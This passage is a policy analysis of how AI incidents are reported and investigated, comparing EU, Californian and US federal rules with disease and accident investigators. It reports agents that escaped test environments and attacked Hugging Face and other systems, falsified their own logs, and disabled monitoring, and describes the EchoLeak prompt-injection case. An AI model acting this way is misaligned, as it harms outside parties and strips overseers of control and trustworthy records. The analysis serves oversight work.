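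The other dispute is whether the attack falls under the Act's exemption for testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably does and so falls outside the reporting rules. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the Act treats a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this attack but that developers may not have to report future ones.

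The duty to report the attack could depend on which model the agents used. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, but most ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. If OpenAI had tested only the research model, the attack would probably have been much the same, but the argument for a duty to report it would have been weaker.

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but it is not clear whether it met the code's five-day deadline. By July 31 the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

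The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An epidemiologist would also start by asking how many cases there were and where. METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The AI Office, however, can insist on an answer and fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading information (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

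Until the threshold is clearer, the number of reports the AI Office receives will depend partly on how each company interprets the law. OpenAI filed a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and no one has demonstrated measurable harm. It had not reported another security incident, known as RubyGems, when a Commission spokesperson discussed it with Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

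Article 73, on high-risk systems, has stricter rules about evidence. The provider must report to the national authority once it finds a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software developers, gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most severe or widespread cases. The provider can send an incomplete report first but must then investigate without delay (Taylor Wessing (2025)). It must not alter evidence in ways that could compromise a later evaluation.

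These rules would not have covered the attack, because a general-purpose model in a hacking test is not a high-risk system. Their start date is also uncertain. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives August 2026, but at least one other duty for high-risk systems, assessing their effect on fundamental rights, now starts on December 2, 2027.

Data protection law can also require reports. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that, under British and European rules, an organisation may have to report a breach of personal data even when no human carried out the attack. But this duty falls mainly on the organisation that held the data. A victim like Hugging Face might have to describe what it lost, but it would not know why another company's agents had attacked.

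### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report such events. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the White House's AI task force announced that developers must report incidents immediately, but it specified no penalty. The task force held its first formal meeting within days and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

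A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's standards institute (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The main kind of event they define is a "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and in doing so gets past the limits on its task or weakens human oversight. The event counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. The agencies also define a control near miss, an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

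The attack on Hugging Face easily fits this definition. OpenAI would have had an incident to report before any agent reached Hugging Face, because the agents had already left their closed environment. The episode in May, when an agent reached the internet, would probably have qualified too.

The practices also address several of OpenAI's mistakes. Under the practices, developers should preserve evidence, but OpenAI said it had erased the agents' earlier messages by rebuilding a server. Developers should also keep logs that agents cannot tamper with; some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their logs. After an incident, developers should find the root cause and strengthen their controls before resuming operation, but OpenAI restarted its tests before it understood the extent of the problem.

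Food companies sometimes withdraw a product before an investigation is finished. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, compared the attack with an outbreak of cyclospora, an intestinal parasite. KQED notes that the lettuce supplier linked to that outbreak withdrew its lettuce while the FDA was still investigating.

The federal definition of a control incident excludes events caused primarily by an outside attacker, such as someone who planted hidden instructions on a web page. That exclusion makes sense in a final classification, but it could cause problems in practice because a developer may not know the cause for weeks. CDC handled the same difficulty in the vaping outbreak with a category for probable cases. A developer could likewise report an unexplained event as a suspected control incident and reclassify it later.

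### The rules compared

The table covers the rules as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU, most powerful general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of the systems | Nobody; reporting is voluntary |
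| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident with a likely causal link to the system | Control incident |
| Near misses | Only deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | Not clearly | No | Yes |
| Testing and internal use | Covered, except for deception in tests designed to elicit it | Disputed | Exempt before release, apart from real-world tests | Training and evaluation covered |
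| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger (72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027) | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most severe cases | The task force demands immediate disclosure |
| Recipient | Cal OES | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National authority | NIST, NSA and CISA |
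| Preserving evidence | No specific duty for incidents | Providers must document incidents | Providers must not compromise evidence | Recommended, with tamper-resistant logs |
| Investigation | Cal OES reviews reports | AI Office can demand information and access to models | Provider investigates and must cooperate with authorities | Developer investigates itself |
| Publication | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | No routine sharing of lessons | No routine sharing of lessons | Channels for sharing with the agencies |

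The federal practices come closest to what an outbreak investigator would want, but companies can ignore them. The binding rules depend much more on harm that has already happened. Even the best deadline in the table starts only when a company discovers an incident or its cause, so it would not shorten delays like Anthropic's, which came mostly from slow detection.

### California's lawsuit

California has tried to get the facts about the attack by other means. On September 30, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the company, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and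 a public nuisance claim, neither of which is specific to AI.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). The state alleges that the company then refused to give details of the rest. According to the state, OpenAI instead sent material that included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026)).

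If this is accurate, the public has learned of about a third of the known incidents, and those may not be typical. The 80 may include many minor events, since there is no agreed definition of losing control. A line list giving the date, model, action and outcome of each would show whether the attack on Hugging Face was exceptional or just the largest of its kind.

According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint also refers to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Because this happened in ordinary internal use and not in a test, it may fit SB 53's fourth kind of incident better than the attack did. If OpenAI reported it to Cal OES, the report would be confidential.

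OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It cited its technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every misled customer instead, the total could be far larger. The documents OpenAI would have to hand over during the case may be more useful to an investigator than the penalties, but they could take years to become public.

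### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21. It had supported the bill only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It now wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and it wants stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

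A monitoring duty would address slow detection, which a reporting deadline cannot fix. OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it is too narrow to cover agents that break into their own developer's systems or Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The proposal came in the last days of the legislative session, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta still described the law's definition of a critical safety incident as narrow.

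Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures would qualify, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would let an agency adjust the list by regulation, since some events will become less informative once people understand them. Health officials revise their lists of notifiable diseases for similar reasons.

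*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the attack on Hugging Face.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the warnings in May and June |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | There would be no dispute over whether a test counts |
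| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | An outside investigation would not have depended on OpenAI's invitation |
| Make it easier to tell whose agents are responsible | Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI before disclosing the attack |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators might have had the messages from the earlier board |
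| Pilot legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less reason to keep early warnings to itself |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI could have checked its repairs |

The recommendation on near misses offers the best chance of preventing an attack, because a report made after an attack can only help prevent the next one. The recommendation on data is the most urgent, because nobody can recover a deleted transcript.

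Governments also need to decide when an incident in one country should trigger a warning to others. The AI Act allows the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, as Arnold and Llerena point out, but sharing is optional. The World Health Organization's four questions would be a reasonable starting point for a firmer rule. One is whether the event is unusual, and the attack on Hugging Face clearly was. If the question about international spread were changed to whether the same model or security flaw could affect other countries, the answer would also be yes.

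Two positive answers are enough to require notification of a disease. If the United States had been given the same 72 hours as health authorities, starting on July 20, it would have had to warn other governments by July 23. Officials could have sent the warning without agreeing on whether the agents had deceived anyone.

### Objections to wider reporting

A law that covered every near miss could swamp the agency with reports. METR's tests showed that agents often try forbidden actions. Suppose a company does 1 million evaluation runs in a month and its closed environments block a forbidden action in 1% of them. If the company had to report each case separately, it would file 10,000 reports that month, and an official could easily miss an important one.

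The company could instead send a monthly table with the number of runs and blocked actions for each model. The run counts would give the agency a denominator for calculating rates, which outsiders still lack for the attack on Hugging Face. The company would need to report individually and promptly any event that reached an outside system or that it could not explain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries to compare mandatory reporting thresholds with voluntary channels. Regulators could use both.

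Wider duties may also protect large companies from competition. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposed amendments would raise costs for smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat", but he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier about the burden on small companies.

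The objection applies more to monitoring than to reporting. Monitoring models throughout training takes staff and computing power, while SB 53's report has only four required items. Few small companies are likely to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. If lawmakers extend the reporting duty to businesses that deploy agents, as Matias and Zhang suggest, the cost to small firms will matter more, and a simple form would help.

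A detailed report can also be dangerous, because it may describe an unrepaired flaw that other attackers could use or reveal how a company trains its models. These risks are a good reason to delay publication, but not to keep the information from a government agency that can protect it. Arnold and Llerena propose sending a brief notice first and the details later when a full report would interfere with stopping an incident. They also warn against too much secrecy, since some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use of their models. Companies need to be warned about flaws in the software they use.

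Legal exposure is the hardest problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to prove. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosures, so another company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to write less. The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps somewhat, but it does not stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

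In 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

A safe harbour should protect the report, not the conduct it describes. If a company could escape liability for a reckless test by reporting it, it would have less reason to be careful. A court could refuse to accept the report as evidence but still allow a victim to prove the case from server logs and witnesses. The protection could also lapse if the company reported late or left out something important. Whoever enforced that condition would need enough access to the company's records to find out what had been left out.

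## Who should investigate: proposals for a permanent body

No US agency has both the legal power and the technical staff to check an AI company's account of an incident. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who had examined the gaps in California's reporting law, made this point in The Guardian in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They want Congress to create a federal investigator. Congress could model it on CDC's disease investigators, the boards that investigate air crashes, or the non-profit evaluators that already study AI models by agreement with companies.

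### Disease investigators who come by invitation

CDC has trained field investigators through its Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) since 1951. Each year, several dozen doctors, nurses, vets and scientists join for two years and learn mainly by working on real outbreaks. Some work at CDC's headquarters and others in state and local health departments. EIS officers helped investigate the 1976 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease.

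EIS officers usually go only where a health department or a foreign government has asked for help. They have little legal power themselves, but the department that invites them often has much more. New York City, for example, can demand medical records and samples. An invitation from an AI company carries no such power, so the people OpenAI invited could study only what the company gave them. An AI field service would resemble the EIS more closely if it worked for a government that could demand evidence.

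The main advantage of such a service is that the same people see many outbreaks, so they can recognise a cause they have met before. CDC publishes findings of wider interest in its weekly bulletin, without patients' names and often before an investigation is over. However, the service depends on the federal budget, so cuts like those of 2025 can leave it unable to help.

### Accident boards

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It has roughly 400 staff and an annual budget of about $140 million. The law requires it to investigate, so it does not need an airline's consent. The board can issue subpoenas, take possession of wreckage and question employees. Airlines and manufacturers contribute specialists but may not send lawyers or insurers.

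The board investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of standards maintained by the UN agency ICAO, applies the same principle worldwide. American courts cannot admit the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but lawyers can use the facts its staff collect. Employees therefore have less reason to keep quiet, and victims can still sue.

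On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Staff of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) oversaw the recovery of the helicopter from the Potomac River, according to the board's *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. In March, long before it finished its investigation, the board urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to close part of a helicopter route whenever planes were using a nearby runway.

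The final report, NTSB (2026), came out on February 17, 2026, nearly 13 months after the crash (House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026)). It contains 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations. The board blamed a combination of factors, including the position of the helicopter route, the workload in the control tower, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of instrument errors, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. Another factor was that the FAA had not acted on earlier recommendations from the board, which cannot force anyone to follow its advice.

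The NTSB has already investigated an AI incident, the 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. After 20 months, the board found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had supervised its safety drivers poorly. An accident board can therefore examine software if it has the records and enough time.

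Annex 13 also specifies which country leads an investigation when several are involved. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft can each send a representative. AISI's July incident happened during British tests of American models. Under a similar rule, Britain would have led the investigation, and the United States could have helped British investigators get the developers' records.

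Arnold and Llerena model their proposed investigator on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it would open a case only after a clear trigger, investigate only that incident, keep some information confidential, and take priority over other agencies to avoid duplicate investigations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents and recommend improvements.

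*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further and proposes involving a government agency in changing a company's security and safety procedures. This would give the agency authority that the NTSB lacks, but engineers may be less candid with an investigator who can also impose expensive changes on their employer.

A state could start on a smaller scale. Utah's AI policy office can exempt companies from some rules while they test products. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a plan by Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy under which companies that received an exemption would pledge to publish the findings of any incident investigation. The state would gain cooperation without a subpoena, but only from companies that wanted an exemption.

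### Evaluators who work by agreement

METR's advantage is that its staff already know the models. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A new government agency would struggle to hire people with these skills.

For METR, money is a smaller problem than the lack of legal power. In the six months to mid-August, it raised commitments of about $71 million, partly for investigating incidents. That is about half of the NTSB's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years. But METR can investigate only if a company agrees, and the company usually decides which information is too confidential to publish.

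METR also has a conflict of interest, since it evaluates models before their release. If an evaluation misses a danger, METR may later have to investigate its own mistake. It published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, less than two weeks before the start of the message board where OpenAI's agents, some of them running on that model, organised the attack on Hugging Face. The NTSB does not certify aircraft, so it could criticise the FAA over the 2025 collision without criticising itself.

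An investigator that holds companies' secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A permanent body that stored unreleased models would need much stronger security than most non-profits have.

| | CDC's field service | US accident board | METR |
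|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Trainees on two-year posts, with experienced supervisors | Career investigators, helped by company specialists | Researchers who test AI models |
| Powers | Mostly those of the health department that invites it | Subpoenas and control of evidence | Whatever the company grants |
| Funding | Federal budget | Federal budget | Donations, plus free use of some companies' models |
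| What starts an investigation | A request from a health department or foreign government | An accident of a kind specified by law | An agreement with a company |
| What it publishes | Findings without patients' names | A full report, recommendations and much of the evidence | A report, which the company may redact |

### METR's plan for investigating misbehaving agents

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, METR set out how outsiders could investigate such incidents. It wants companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents clearly violate people's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

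Some of METR's questions are about the incident itself. Investigators should ask which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed. They should also ask whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The other questions are about the cause, namely whether particular training runs rewarded the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause.

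To answer them, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct events
- interview the company's staff
- use AI to search the training data for similar incidents

If the search of the training data found 1,000 earlier episodes in which the model had broken out of its environment and earned a reward, training would be a likely cause. This would not prove it, since the same training might also have included thousands of episodes that discouraged escape. METR therefore suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. These test the effect of training, as AISI's replays tested the effect of instructions. They can be very expensive because they require training another model.

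METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first doing a narrower one and publishing the basic facts from it. The Hugging Face investigation was of this narrower kind, but OpenAI's terms did not require a full one to follow.

METR's central question is about motive, because a harmful action alone does not show that a model has harmful aims. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that when researchers have looked more closely at worrying behavior, they have mostly found benign explanations. It calls this follow-up "model forensics." The equivalent in an outbreak investigation is verifying the diagnosis. Anthropic's break-ins show the risk of stopping at a benign explanation. At first the company mostly blamed a faulty setup, but it later found that its models had also been reckless.

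### The records an investigator needs

METR's plan mostly covers access, but investigators also need the company to have kept the right evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in aviation and other industries to list what could go wrong and which records would reveal it. It groups the causes of an incident into three kinds.

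System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt (its standing instructions) and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behavior and do not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

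The scheme is useful because different causes need different fixes. In AISI's GitHub incident, for example, training that left out impossible tasks was a likely system factor, and the open internet connection was a contextual one. AISI's replays suggest that the cognitive error was a failure in choosing an action, which better information alone would not fix. It first looked like a failure of understanding because the model described its target as simulated.

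Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in every incident report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant parts, with private details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and its supporting software, with times and identifiers |
| System documents and access | Exact model and version, public documentation, and settings needed to repeat the run | Training details, a log of changes to each version, and secure access to the model |
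| Tools | What each tool was, its version and what it let the agent do | What the agent tried to do with it, how it got access, what came back and any errors |

They show the difference this would make with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. The public notices described the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. But without logs, nobody outside the company could tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a request from its user or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Outsiders also couldn't judge whether the fix was adequate.

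Companies may not keep these records for long. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Claude's January break-in happened in Anthropic's own tests and went unnoticed until August. If it had happened in a customer's account under the 30-day rule, the log would have been deleted by early March.

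Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent has access to bank accounts or other sensitive tools, and extending the period once an investigation begins. Longer storage exposes more private conversations to theft or misuse, so limiting it to riskier uses makes sense.

The scheme is also better suited to investigating one agent than 1,200. It would treat the messages that drew agents into the Hugging Face attack as contextual information in each agent's log. An investigator would still have to put the logs in order and compare agents that read the messages with agents that did not to see how the behavior spread.

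### What lawmakers have proposed

Most of the bills before Congress would give the government a task other than investigating incidents. A bill published in July by Senator Warner's office (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board for testing frontier models before their public release. According to PYMNTS, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days, and would require the department to inform Congress of the most serious ones within 48 hours.

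A draft bill from Representative Obernolte's office (2026) would license outside organisations to audit frontier developers and assess how they manage catastrophic risks. This could give evaluators a firmer legal position. But auditing a company's general practices is different from investigating one event, just as inspecting a restaurant is different from tracing a case of food poisoning.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)). Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, so a lawmaker who wanted only an investigative body would have to accept both the department and the pause.

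*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on November 18, describes the proposal closest to an accident board. The United States has tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to study major hacks. In 2024 the board published a severe report on Microsoft's security failures. But it could not issue subpoenas, and in January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. A new board would need legal power to obtain evidence and members whom the government could not easily remove.

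Congress can also investigate incidents itself. A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is under way, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony in September. House Democrats have signalled plans to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Committees can issue subpoenas, but they have few people who could analyse a thousand agent transcripts, and their priorities change with elections.

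Outside the United States, AISI has the technical staff for this work but depends on companies for access. The EU's AI Office can demand information, but as GovAI points out, EU rules do not require an independent external investigation of an incident.

Any new body would have to recruit from a small group of experts who often move between governments and companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on California's AI law, lists contributors who have since joined Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI. The body would need rules to keep its staff off cases involving a recent or likely future employer.

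### Is each incident unique?

A short line list suggests that the AI incidents of 2026 had something in common, although they differed in many details. This matters because outbreak methods depend on comparing cases, and would be of little use if every incident had its own cause. An accident board would then be better, because it can study one event in great depth.

| Incident | Was the model stuck on its task? | Route to the internet | Who noticed first |
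|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Often; no OpenAI model had solved 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' board | Through a shared server | Hugging Face |
| Claude's four break-ins during tests | In three of the four | An open connection | Anthropic, by searching its records |
| Mythos 5 attacks a GitHub project | Yes | AISI had allowed access | AISI's security team |

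The models had often failed at their task before they attacked outsiders. Failure may have contributed to the attacks, but this is only a hypothesis, because models also fail at many tasks without attacking anyone. All the incidents also come from hacking tests, where a model is supposed to look for ways to break in. An investigator with records from several companies could check whether the pattern holds in ordinary work.

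A general rise in AI capability could also be a common cause of incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at the same level on its loss-of-control scale and asks whether the leading companies have crossed the same capability threshold. If they have, similar incidents could occur at several companies within months, even if the companies share no software.

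Companies also use some of the same tools and test suppliers, and one company's records may be too small to reveal a shared fault. Suppose five companies use the same testing tool, and each normally expects an average of one serious incident every five years. If each has one in the same year, the group has had five incidents when it would normally expect one.

A company looking only at its own records would see little reason for alarm, since the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 18%:

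1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18

An investigator who pooled the records would see five incidents where one was expected, an excess that none of the five companies could discover alone. If the incidents were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%, so the investigator would have good reason to look for a common cause.

The NTSB also compares accidents, and the CDC sometimes studies a single unusual patient, so the two designs overlap. But an AI board that opened a case only after a major incident would miss patterns among small ones.

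### Evidence that companies hold and agents can change

After an AI incident, one company may hold nearly all the transcripts and the only copy of the model. This is a serious objection to a field service that investigates only by invitation, but the methods of outbreak investigation can still be useful. Having the evidence in one place would be an advantage to an investigator with the legal power to obtain it, who could search it all at once.

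AI companies do not hold all the evidence about an incident. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own systems, according to TechSpot. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, The Decoder reports. An investigator could ask Hugging Face and the four platforms for their records and check them against OpenAI's.

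Falsified records are harder to deal with. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts, whereas a vaping patient could mislead an interviewer but could not rewrite a laboratory result. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure. Aviation similarly uses flight data recorders that a crew cannot rewrite. A company could send a copy of its logs to a separate system that its agents cannot reach, and an investigator could compare the copy with the original.

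Another difference is that companies replace models within months. Opus 4.7 was one of the models involved in Claude's break-ins that spring, and METR published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 in September. An investigation as long as the NTSB's into the 2025 collision would end after several newer models had been released. Its findings could still be useful, because a company may train its next model with similar data and methods. But researchers could test this only if the company had kept the old model.

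Storing a copy of a model is cheap. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Running it securely would cost far more. CDC's old blood samples helped explain an outbreak that had puzzled the agency for more than a decade. A stored model could be just as useful once researchers have better ways to examine it.

Investigators also depend on AI to read the evidence, sometimes on the model they are investigating. Epidemiologists' laboratory tests can be wrong, so they check them on samples whose results they already know. People investigating an AI incident could similarly check the AI they use on planted incidents, and compare its results with those of models from other companies. Those models may still make the same mistakes, so people would have to check a sample of the results. A permanent body could build a collection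 of test cases, which three visitors with six days could not do.

### Acting before the investigation is complete

Public health is most useful for deciding when to act. Ziosi and colleagues write that governments may lock in bad policy if they act too soon and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The CDC faced the same choice in 2019, when it warned people about street vaping products months before the lung-fluid results.

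An accident board can also act early, as the NTSB did with its advice on the helicopter route, but it can only make recommendations, whereas some health officials can order a restaurant to close. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power to make companies slow or shut down a model that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

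If the same officials investigated incidents and ordered shutdowns, companies would have a reason to hide early warnings from them. Health departments do both jobs, but a doctor who reports a patient rarely loses money when the department acts, whereas an AI company could lose its main product. It would therefore be safer for an investigator to issue urgent recommendations within days and for another agency to decide whether to act on them. If that agency did nothing, it would have to explain why publicly, so that its inaction would not go unnoticed as the FAA's apparently did before the 2025 collision.
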